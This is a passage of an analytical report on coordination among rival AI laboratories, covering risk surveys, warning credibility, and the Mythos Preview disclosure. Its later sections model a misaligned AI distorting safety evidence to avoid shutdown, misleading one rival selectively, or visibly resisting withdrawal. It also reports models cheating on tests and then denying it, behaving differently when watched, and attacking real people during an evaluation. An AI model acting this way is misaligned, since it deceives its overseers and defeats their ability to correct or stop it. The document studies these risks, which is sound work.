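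Evidence of unknown quality can also have the opposite effect from evidence that everyone knows is poor. Suppose the public reading is 8 and its error has a known standard deviation of 2.7. If everyone knows that the errors in the laboratories' own tests have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the private signal needed falls from 2.5 to −3.5, because both laboratories rely on the alarming public reading. If the laboratories know only that the standard deviation for their own tests is between 0.5 and 2, the signal needed rises to about 4.2.

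Whether uncertain information makes a crisis more or less likely depends on which choice pays a fixed amount. In a currency crisis, speculators who do not attack get a fixed payoff, so uncertain information discourages attacks. Ui suggests that the Thai central bank delayed the fall of the baht in 1997 by hiding how much of its foreign reserves it had spent. In a debt crisis, creditors who refuse to renew a loan and take the collateral get the fixed payoff, so uncertain information makes a crisis more likely.

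Continuing AI development probably does not have a fixed payoff. The baseline table sets that payoff at 0 even though the danger remains. This doesn't affect players who weigh probabilities, since only the gap between the two choices matters to them, but it does affect players who compare worst cases. If we subtract the stakes from every payoff, so that continuing is worse when the danger is greater, the private signal these players need before acting falls from 4.4 to about 4.0 after a reading of 8, and from 7.5 to about 6.9 after a reading of 2. Laboratories that consider the worst result of continuing are thus more willing to act, so an analyst should find out whether decision-makers see continuing as the safe choice.

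### What AI experts believe

Surveys of AI experts show wide disagreement, and the results depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons over three rounds, saw each other's answers and could revise their own. Aumann had mentioned this method as a practical way to reconcile probabilities.

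The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. The research team's definition of a catastrophe included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and organisations took no new measures, the experts on average put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. The average was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and it stayed above 10% for five of them even with practical safety measures in place.

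These figures cover more than loss of control of AI, because "dangerous capabilities" also includes deliberate misuse and accidents, and a financial loss could count as a catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts could differ much more.

The largest source on extinction is an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 38% in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely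 bad outcome, and that this share reached 51% on another version of the question.

Other groups gave very different answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to nearly the same question, but people chose to attend, so they were probably already more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

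| Respondents | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same | Median 40–60% |
| Forecasters in a tournament | Extinction from AI this century | About 3% |

To publish one number, an institute would have to choose among these groups, and rivals could each cite the group that suited them. Asking AI systems would not resolve the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question. These models learned from human writing, much of it the same, so their answers are hardly independent of the human debate.

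Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

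On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the claim that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly scored 1.3 among safety researchers, 2.9 among academics and 2.7 among people in industry. The claim that catastrophic risks are overstated scored 1.6, 3.3 and 3.6 in the same groups. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An official could truthfully report that experts broadly agree that the risk deserves attention, but the official's audience would learn little about how high the experts think the stakes are.

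Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the ideas of AI safety. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts. But worried people may be more likely to study them, and the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

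This disagreement may also affect people who never look at the evidence. Field compares it to scepticism about climate science, which delayed policy, but the survey does not test whether doubts about AI risk have a similar effect. In the global game, dissent from an alarming public reading does the most damage when the true stakes are below 5, where private evidence alone is not enough.

### Whether more evidence would close the gap

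A standard result is that two people who see the same evidence for long enough end up agreeing, even if they started far apart. The result assumes that both know how to interpret the evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that the two can keep disagreeing if they are even slightly unsure how to interpret it.

Two rivals can disagree more after seeing the same test results. Suppose a public test flags a dangerous system 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, unless the test is faulty, in which case it flags every system 90% of the time. Two laboratories, Alder and Birch, both think there is a 10% chance that the test is faulty, but Alder starts with a 50% probability that a system is dangerous and Birch with 5%. After hundreds of runs, 90% of which flag the system, Alder's probability is about 91%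 and Birch's is about 34%. The gap has grown from 45 to 56 percentage points, and further runs will not reduce it because both laboratories already know how often the test flags the system. Birch still thinks a faulty test is the more likely explanation.

A different test would help much more. Suppose a second test uses another method, has an independent 10% chance of being faulty, and also flags the system 90% of the time. Alder's probability then rises to 99% and Birch's to 84%. If sceptics doubt a method, repeating it on every new model may persuade them less than one result from a method with different weaknesses.

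In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, each person can be almost certain of eventually learning the truth and almost certain that the other will not. This can happen however small their doubts about how to interpret the evidence, but it depends on what they think of very unlikely results. In the main example, such small doubts can sustain lasting disagreement if the probability of extreme results falls slowly, but not if it falls as fast as in a normal distribution. Opinions may also converge for a long time and then separate again as people begin to draw on finer details of the evidence. Growing agreement among AI experts would therefore not guarantee eventual consensus.

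Very strong evidence can weaken the case it seems to support. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Finding radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but finding it everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. Similarly, if a safety test flagged every AI model, including obviously weak ones, that would suggest the test was faulty.

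### How the American and Chinese governments see each other

For rival governments, the important unknown is what each thinks the other believes about the danger. Public statements give only indirect evidence of this. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described both sides' positions shortly before a meeting planned for September 2026 between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Trump argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and had repeatedly said that whichever nation leads in AI "wins". American officials accused China of extracting capabilities from American AI systems, while China accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a monopoly.

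Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace shows how a warning can feed this suspicion. He wrote that a slower global pace would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposals a "Cold War playbook". Chinese readers could reasonably see the essay as evidence about American aims as much as about AI.

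None of this shows that either government thinks the other is unworried. A government may believe that its rival fears AI but would still exploit a pause, which in the model means a large temptation t rather than a low q. Inspections could reduce the temptation, while evidence of the other side's private concern could raise q. If k is 10, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 on both sides lowers the cutoff from 7 to 5 when t is 0, but only from 9.4 to 9 when t is 8.

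Some people close to the debate think these expectations could change. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was a growing need to cooperate on AI. In the same Associated Press article, Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was unnecessary. She thought the two leaders needed only to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". In the model, such a statement could help even without new evidence about AI, as long as each government believed the other meant it.

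## Judging a warning that comes from a competitor

The laboratories best placed to discover a danger usually compete with those they would need to warn. If one laboratory, Alder, announces that its newest model is dangerous, its rival Birch has reason to be careful, because Alder may be exaggerating to slow Birch down. If Alder is right, Birch has also learned that Alder has built something powerful, and may speed up to catch up.

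### The Mythos Preview disclosure

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software before others built similar models. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

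Anthropic also said in the announcement that Mythos had the highest scores of any model so far on a range of coding tests, and in a longer technical document it described a "striking leap" over its previous best model. Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed Mythos on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). He accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported.

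The suspicion was still alive in October, when Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to this kind of argument that experts with no ties to the large companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Alexander's two points count against the idea that the companies invented the danger, but they don't show that any particular warning is accurate, since a sincerely worried company may still publish only its most alarming results.

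### Why a rival may not believe the warning

The payoff table shows why Alder's word alone is weak evidence. When Birch acts, Alder gains k if it also acts and t if it continues. As long as the temptation t is above zero, Alder is better off when Birch acts, whatever Alder intends to do. Alder would therefore like Birch to think the stakes are high even when they are not.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this problem to two competing laboratories. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

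In the first of the paper's two results, both laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their position in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past as well as on current conditions.

The earlier game with a public reading can behave similarly. When γ was 100, any reading between 2.1 and 7.9 allowed two stable outcomes. Suppose the reading starts at 1 and rises slowly, and each laboratory expects the other to keep doing what it has been doing. Both continue until the reading passes 7.9. If the reading instead starts at 9 and falls slowly, both act until it drops below 2.1. So at a reading of 7, the laboratories continue in the first case and act in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

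Private evidence alone would not keep the laboratories in this trap, because without a public reading no cutoff above 5 would last. An analyst who sees two laboratories with very high cutoffs for action should therefore ask what leads each to expect the other's cutoff to stay high.

The paper's second result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in all the evidence it and its rival share by disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. An example shows how much damage this can do even if every published result is true. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones, and Birch starts with a 20% probability that Alder's system is dangerous.

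| What Birch believes about the published alarm | Birch's probability of danger |
|---|---|
| Alder ran one test | 69% |
| Alder ran either one test or ten, with equal probability | 39% |
| Alder ran ten independent tests and would publish any alarm | 28% |

The alarm is weak evidence in the last case because about 65% of harmless systems would set off at least one of ten tests. The middle row is more worrying because Alder loses most of its credibility even if it ran a single test and reported it honestly, since Birch cannot rule out that Alder ran more.

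The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to verifying the evidence itself. In the example, if Birch ran the test once on the same system and also got an alarm, its estimate of the probability of danger would rise from 39% to 85%. The prospect of this check would also discourage Alder from selecting which results to publish. If Birch could not run the test, it would need to know about the results Alder did not publish, and evaluators working inside Alder could tell it about them.

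However, Birch may need a model about as capable as Alder's to reproduce a finding. If so, rivals with models nearly as capable as the sender's are best able to check a warning, and a laboratory far behind has to take more on trust.

The paper also examines whether current early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that a laboratory could not gain by misreporting. It proposes a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. An agreed structure could leave a laboratory less room to choose its evidence afterwards. But a developer has a reason to understate the danger in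 a safety case for its own product and to overstate it when warning a competitor, so a scoring method would have to guard against both.

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Outsiders could test much of what Anthropic claimed. The British government's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

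Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic's partners reported far more flaws, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

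Half of the claim held up well and the other half remained uncertain. Even specialists had trouble checking it. Epoch AI found that some sceptics had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic had given its partners.

To make its claims checkable, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash for many flaws that nobody had yet repaired. A hash is a short code computed from the details of a flaw. Once Anthropic releases those details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April. Publishing hashes stops a company from inventing findings later, but the company can still choose which findings to mention.

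Withholding a profitable product can also be evidence of sincerity, but only if an insincere company would be unwilling to make the same sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses such costly signals as a way for the United States to reassure rival states about its intentions. Anthropic may have sacrificed little by withholding its Mythos model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

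OpenAI was unusually well placed to judge the warning. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and also planned to release it only to a small group of companies. That plan is better evidence of what OpenAI believed than Altman's remark, since a competitor has a reason to belittle a rival's announcement. But the plan is not conclusive, because a restricted release can also be good marketing.

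### How a true warning can speed up a rival

An older worry about AI races is that information can be harmful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first, and found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Ding asks whether a safety warning can also increase the danger, even if it contains no technical details and everyone accepts that it is true.

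In Ding's example, the laboratory in Alder's position tests its system and has a 20% chance of finding verifiable evidence of danger. Alder also knows whether its research is at an advanced stage, which Birch can't see. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Of the laboratories that find a danger, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those that don't.

If Alder finds a danger, it can publish the evidence or stay silent. Publishing requires work, such as independent validation and removing details that attackers could use, and the cost of this work is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 12. Publishing also brings Alder a return, b. Part of this return comes from defenders using the warning to make an accident less likely, which benefits Alder because an accident would harm both laboratories.

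Birch sees whether Alder has issued a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit. Speeding up adds 10 to Birch's payoff if Alder is advanced, because Birch may still be able to catch up, and adds nothing otherwise. It also subtracts 3 in either case, plus another 3 for added accident risk if the danger is real.

Before any news, Birch thinks there is a 22% chance that Alder is advanced, and it would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up. Confirming the danger, by itself, makes speeding up less attractive. But if every laboratory that found a danger published it, a warning would also raise Birch's estimate of the chance that Alder is advanced to 70%. Speeding up would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1, so Birch would speed up even though it fully believed the warning. Once the danger is confirmed, Birch breaks even on speeding up when the chance that Alder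 is advanced is 60%.

Alder loses 3 from pursuit if it is advanced and 1 if it is not, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. If v is the probability that Birch speeds up after a warning, an advanced laboratory publishes when its other losses from publishing are below b − 3v, and a less advanced one publishes when they are below b − v. Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often than less advanced ones with the same evidence.

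Birch takes this into account. Suppose b is 4. If Birch always sped up after a warning, only 8% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger would publish it, compared with 25% of the others. The chance that Alder was advanced, given a warning, would then be only 44%, and speeding up would not be worthwhile. If Birch never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, so that chance would be 70% and speeding up would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, Birch speeds up after 60.6% of warnings, which keeps the chance at exactly 60% and leaves Birch indifferent between speeding up and not.

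The table gives Ding's results for two values of b and for a version with a confidential channel. The first two rows cover only laboratories that have found a danger.

| | b = 4 | b = 7 | b = 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report it | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Other laboratories that report it | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Chance that the sender of a public warning is advanced | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
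| Chance that Birch speeds up after a public warning | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

A public warning lets defenders cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but Birch adds 4 points if it speeds up in response. Warnings therefore reduce risk overall only if Birch speeds up after fewer than 75% of them. Warnings reduce risk when b is 4 but not when b is 7. In these two cases, laboratories issue public warnings in only 4% to 8% of projects, so the overall probability of an accident stays very close to the 3.6% it would be without any warnings.

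### When rewards for warning do harm

Raising b from 4 to 7 in this example means giving Alder a larger outside reward for publishing, such as a subsidy, legal protection or good publicity. More laboratories then publish, but Birch also responds to each warning more aggressively. Until b reaches 6.6, the chance that the sender is advanced stays at 60%. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories as before would notice nothing wrong.

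If Alder gets no outside reward, its decision to publish shows that the warning makes an accident less likely on balance, because Alder would not otherwise pay to publish and risk its lead. Without a reward, b is only 0.75 in the example, and few laboratories publish. A modest reward reduces accident risk, which is lowest when b is about 2.5. When b is above 4.95, public warnings do more harm than good.

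Ding also finds a second equilibrium when b is 1 or less, in which no laboratory issues a warning. Each expects Birch to treat any warning as a sign of an advanced project and speed up in response. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from issuing a warning.

This changes what Altman's accusation implies. If the Mythos announcement attracted customers, Anthropic received an outside reward for publishing it. Its decision to publish would then not show that publishing had reduced the risk, even if every technical claim in the announcement were true. There is direct evidence of a benefit, though. By June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

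It is unknown whether the announcement also sped up OpenAI. OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work a week later, but it had begun that programme in February, and giving defenders more access is not the same as speeding up research. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule. But OpenAI has responded quickly to news of progress elsewhere. By its own account, it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough by someone else.

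Publishing the details of an advance has a different effect from revealing only that it exists. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead. This would be hard to do with a model like Mythos Preview, because attackers could read the findings too.

### Confidential reports

Alder could instead report the danger privately to defenders, without Birch finding out. In Ding's example, a private report reaches fewer defenders and cuts accident risk by 2 percentage points rather than 3. Alder's return is 3.75, slightly less than the 4 it gets from a public warning.

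Adding the option to report confidentially cuts how often Birch speeds up after a public warning from 60.6% to 8.3%. An advanced laboratory gains only 0.25 more by going public than by reporting confidentially, and loses 3 if Birch speeds up. If Birch sped up after more than 8.3% of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and Birch would then have no reason to speed up after a public warning. With the confidential channel, laboratories also report more of the dangers they find, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without it.

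Compulsory publication would do worse in the same example. Birch would know that the senders were not a selected group, so it would speed up every time, raising accident risk by 0.2 percentage points. If laboratories had to report every danger through the confidential channel instead, risk would fall by 0.4 points, provided nothing leaked.

These numbers come from a model with one sender and one rival, in which a warning proves the danger beyond doubt. A warning about a software flaw comes close to this, because a working attack demonstrates the flaw. A claim that a model is scheming would be much harder to prove, so Birch would have to worry about both exaggeration and lost ground. The effect can also reverse if Alder's lead is too large for Birch to overcome, because news of that lead would discourage Birch from speeding up.

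Ding's Birch also cannot join Alder in slowing down. The payoff table shows how news of progress could affect that choice. Suppose k is 10, private errors are very small, and a true warning raises the stakes from 4 to 6. With no temptation, the cutoff is 5, so the warning leads both laboratories to act. But if Birch also learns that it could catch up if Alder paused, Birch's temptation rises from 0 to 5. This raises the cutoff to about 6.7, and both laboratories continue.

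A confidential report to defenders would keep this news from Birch, but it would also leave Birch unaware of the danger. That may be good enough if defenders can remove the danger by fixing software. If both laboratories must slow down to remove it, Birch has to see the evidence, and Alder has to know that Birch has seen it.

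## Allowing for an AI that distorts the evidence

A laboratory may have reason to exaggerate or hide a danger, but in the models so far the danger itself has no effect on what anyone believes. That assumption suits a software flaw but may not suit a misaligned AI, because Alder and Birch learn about such a system largely by watching how it behaves. If a shutdown would frustrate the system's goals, the system could benefit from making joint action look unnecessary or hopeless. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a regime facing a revolt secretly distorts what its citizens see.

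### A regime that hides its weakness

Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, uses a version of the many-actor model, in which joint action succeeds if enough actors take part. The actors are citizens, the action is an uprising, and the hardness h is the regime's strength. The regime knows h. Each citizen sees only a private signal,

x = h + d + ε,

where d is a hidden distortion that makes the regime look stronger and ε is the citizen's own error. A regime that survives gets h, minus the share of citizens who revolt, minus the cost of the distortion. A regime that falls gets nothing and still pays for any distortion.

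The simplest case has a cost of λ per unit of distortion. Very weak regimes do not distort, because surviving would cost them more than it is worth, and very strong ones do not need to. All the regimes in between distort just enough to reach the same apparent strength, y. Let h\* be the weakest regime that survives, x\* the signal below which citizens revolt, c the cost of joining and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If citizens start with no view of the regime's strength, three conditions determine the outcome:

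- the weakest survivor breaks even, so h\* = Φ((x\* − y)/σ) + λ(y − h\*);
- a little more distortion would cost as much as it saves, so λ = φ((x\* − y)/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve;
- a citizen with signal x\* is indifferent, so h\* = [(1 − c)/c] × Φ((h\* − x\*)/σ).

If c is 0.4, an uprising against an honest regime succeeds when the regime's strength, h, is below 0.6. If the regime can distort signals, with λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the uprising succeeds only when h is below about 0.30. Every regime with a strength between 0.30 and 0.55 then looks like one of strength 0.55. At a strength of 0.4, 99% of citizens would join an uprising against an honest regime, but only 5% join when the regime distorts signals.

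The citizens know this. If every regime added the same amount to the signals, they would subtract it. But the distortion depends on the regime's true strength, which they are trying to find out. A citizen with a signal of 0.55 thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the regime has distorted it. She still stays at home, because a regime that has misled her has probably discouraged everyone else too, and she puts the chance of a successful uprising below 1%.

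*Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Edmond 2007), an earlier version of the work, also stresses that even rational citizens may misjudge how much manipulation there is. Real people probably do worse. Little (2017) cites evidence from economics, psychology and political science that many people do not fully adjust for manipulated information even when they should.

### Why better evidence can help the regime

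More precise signals can protect the regime when the AI distorts the evidence, whereas without distortion the size of the errors did not affect whether the action succeeded, as long as they were small. In the table, λ is 1 and c is 0.4 throughout.

| Standard deviation of each citizen's error | Uprising succeeds if h is below |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 |
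| 0.01 | 0.05 |

A small distortion that takes little effort can move almost all citizens across the cutoff when signals are precise, because most of them see nearly the same thing. The same distortion changes few decisions when signals are noisy, and at a standard deviation of 0.4 it is not worth the effort. Edmond shows more generally that, for a fixed number of signals, the regime is harder to overthrow once each signal is precise enough.

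Adding sources usually has the opposite effect, because the regime must distort more of them. In the case above, the outcome depends only on the product λσ. Suppose citizens have four independent sources instead of one, each with an error of 0.1, and the regime needs separate effort to distort each. Averaging the sources halves σ, but λ rises to 4, so the product doubles and the uprising succeeds if h is below 0.46 instead of 0.30. With 16 sources, the regime stops distorting and the limit returns to 0.60.

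The exception is a regime with strong economies of scale in controlling information. If a single distortion reached all four sources at no extra cost, the limit would fall to 0.18, and the citizens would be worse off than with one source. In this example, adding sources helps only if the cost of distortion grows faster than the square root of the number of sources.

Similarly, four laboratories that all run the same safety test may have given a misaligned system only one thing to distort.

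### Seeming harmless or seeming unstoppable

The regime in Edmond's model discourages an uprising by looking strong. An AI could also avoid joint action against it by looking harmless. Either impression lowers the apparent stakes, but the two require different evidence and can undermine each other.

Suppose removing the danger would be worth 20 to each laboratory, joint action would succeed with probability 0.5, and taking part costs 4. The stakes are 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6, which is above the cutoff of 5 in the baseline game. If the system looks less dangerous, so that removing the danger seems to be worth only 14, the stakes appear to be 3. They also appear to be 3 if removing the danger still seems to be worth 20 but the probability of success seems to be only 0.35.

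A system that looks more powerful may seem harder to stop, but it may also look more dangerous. If the apparent chance of success falls to 35% while the apparent value of removing the danger rises to 30, the stakes appear to be 6.5 and the laboratories have more reason to act. A system that hides its ability looks less dangerous but easier to stop. With an apparent value of 14 and a 70% chance of success, the stakes still appear to be 5.8. Misleading evidence about a system's goals need not have these offsetting effects, because a powerful system that seems well behaved looks safe without looking easy to stop. False reassurance about goals may therefore be a more serious problem for joint action than false evidence about ability.

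There are other reasons to be cautious about applying Edmond's model to AI. The regime in the model knows its own strength and how citizens will interpret their signals, and it chooses its distortion deliberately. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an AI system can also mislead its developers without any such plan, for instance because training rewarded behaviour that merely looked good. Developers end up with false beliefs either way, but an unplanned distortion that does not change with the stakes is easier to correct, because testers can measure the error and subtract it.

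### Misleading only one rival

An AI used by several companies or governments might give them different evidence. Suppose that in the baseline game the true stakes are 6, private errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a misaligned AI lowers Birch's signal by 2 but does not change Alder's. The result depends on what each laboratory suspects.

| Situation | Alder acts | Birch acts | Both act | Only one acts |
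|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 84% | 84% | 71% | 27% |
| Distortion, and neither suspects it | 84% | 16% | 13% | 73% |
| Distortion, and both had thought it 50% likely | 84% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| Distortion, and only Alder knows | 32% | 16% | 5% | 38% |
| Distortion, and both know | 84% | 84% | 71% | 27% |

If neither suspects anything, both keep the cutoff of 5, and the most likely result is that Alder acts alone and bears the loss. If both think the distortion is 50% likely, Birch adds 1 to its signal, which corrects half the error. Edmond's citizens face a more complicated form of this problem. If both know the exact distortion, Birch adds 2 and the distortion has no effect.

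Joint action is least likely when only Alder knows. Alder realises that Birch will probably see no reason to act, so it raises its cutoff to about 6.5. Alder could warn Birch, but Birch may suspect its competitor of exaggerating. Comparing signals would not settle the matter either, because Birch's signal would be at least 2 below Alder's about 8% of the time by chance alone, and each laboratory could blame a gap on the other's judgement or motives instead of on the AI.

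Misleading one laboratory also does more damage than spreading the same distortion over both. If the AI lowered each laboratory's signal by 1 and neither suspected it, the chance that both acted would be 25%, compared with 13% when it lowers only Birch's signal by 2. Joint action requires both laboratories, so protecting the evidence of the more easily misled one matters most.

Suspicion can prevent joint action even if the AI has distorted nothing. Suppose each laboratory trusts its own signal but believes that the AI has lowered its rival's by 2 without the rival noticing. As with rivals who each think the other is less alarmed, both cutoffs rise to about 9.2, and the laboratories almost never act when the stakes are 6. Reports that AI systems deceive their testers could therefore make joint action less likely if each laboratory concludes that only its rival has been deceived.

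### When a visible defence reveals something

Edmond's regime acts in secret, and his model has a single equilibrium. Visible defences work differently. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a policymaker who can make an attack less attractive before it begins, as a central bank does when it raises interest rates to protect its currency. Higher rates make attacking more expensive, but speculators also learn something about the bank from the increase, because only some banks would find it worth the cost.

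In the earlier case with c at 0.4 and σ at 0.1, without hidden distortion, suppose using the defence lowers the defender's payoff by 0.3. If everyone believes that a defender who uses it will survive, nobody attacks one who does. A defender weaker than 0.30 would lose more by using the defence than it would gain by surviving. One stronger than about 0.44 would lose less from the small attack it faces than from using the defence. Only defenders between those values use it, and they all survive, so the belief is correct.

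In another equilibrium, people would treat the measure as a sign of desperation and attack anyway, so no defender uses it, and attacks succeed whenever strength is below 0.6. Expectations thus determine both whether the attack succeeds and which policy is best for the defender, which Angeletos and colleagues call a policy trap. An earlier version of their paper, *Coordination and Policy Traps*, adds that the range of defenders who use such a measure shrinks as private information becomes more precise. In the example, halving the errors narrows the range to between 0.30 and about 0.37.

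Being able to send such a signal is not always an advantage. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives an example in which signalling helps a strong policymaker and harms a weak one when private information is fairly imprecise.

By analogy, a developer that suddenly spent heavily to make its AI harder to withdraw, or an AI that visibly resisted shutdown, would reveal that it considered a shutdown possible and worth preventing. Rivals could take either event as evidence that joint action would fail or that it might succeed, and the theory doesn't predict which. Agreeing in advance on how to interpret such events would reduce that uncertainty.

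### What tests of current models suggest

The evidence that AI systems distort safety tests is stronger than the evidence that they do so as part of a plan. Duan and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved better when they believed they were being evaluated, but add that researchers still dispute whether current systems have the kind of goals that strategic deception requires. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

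Good results are also hard to interpret. In July 2026, during one of the institute's evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

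The bias may sometimes make models look less safe. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that really believed this might behave worse in a test than in ordinary use. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The institute's researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

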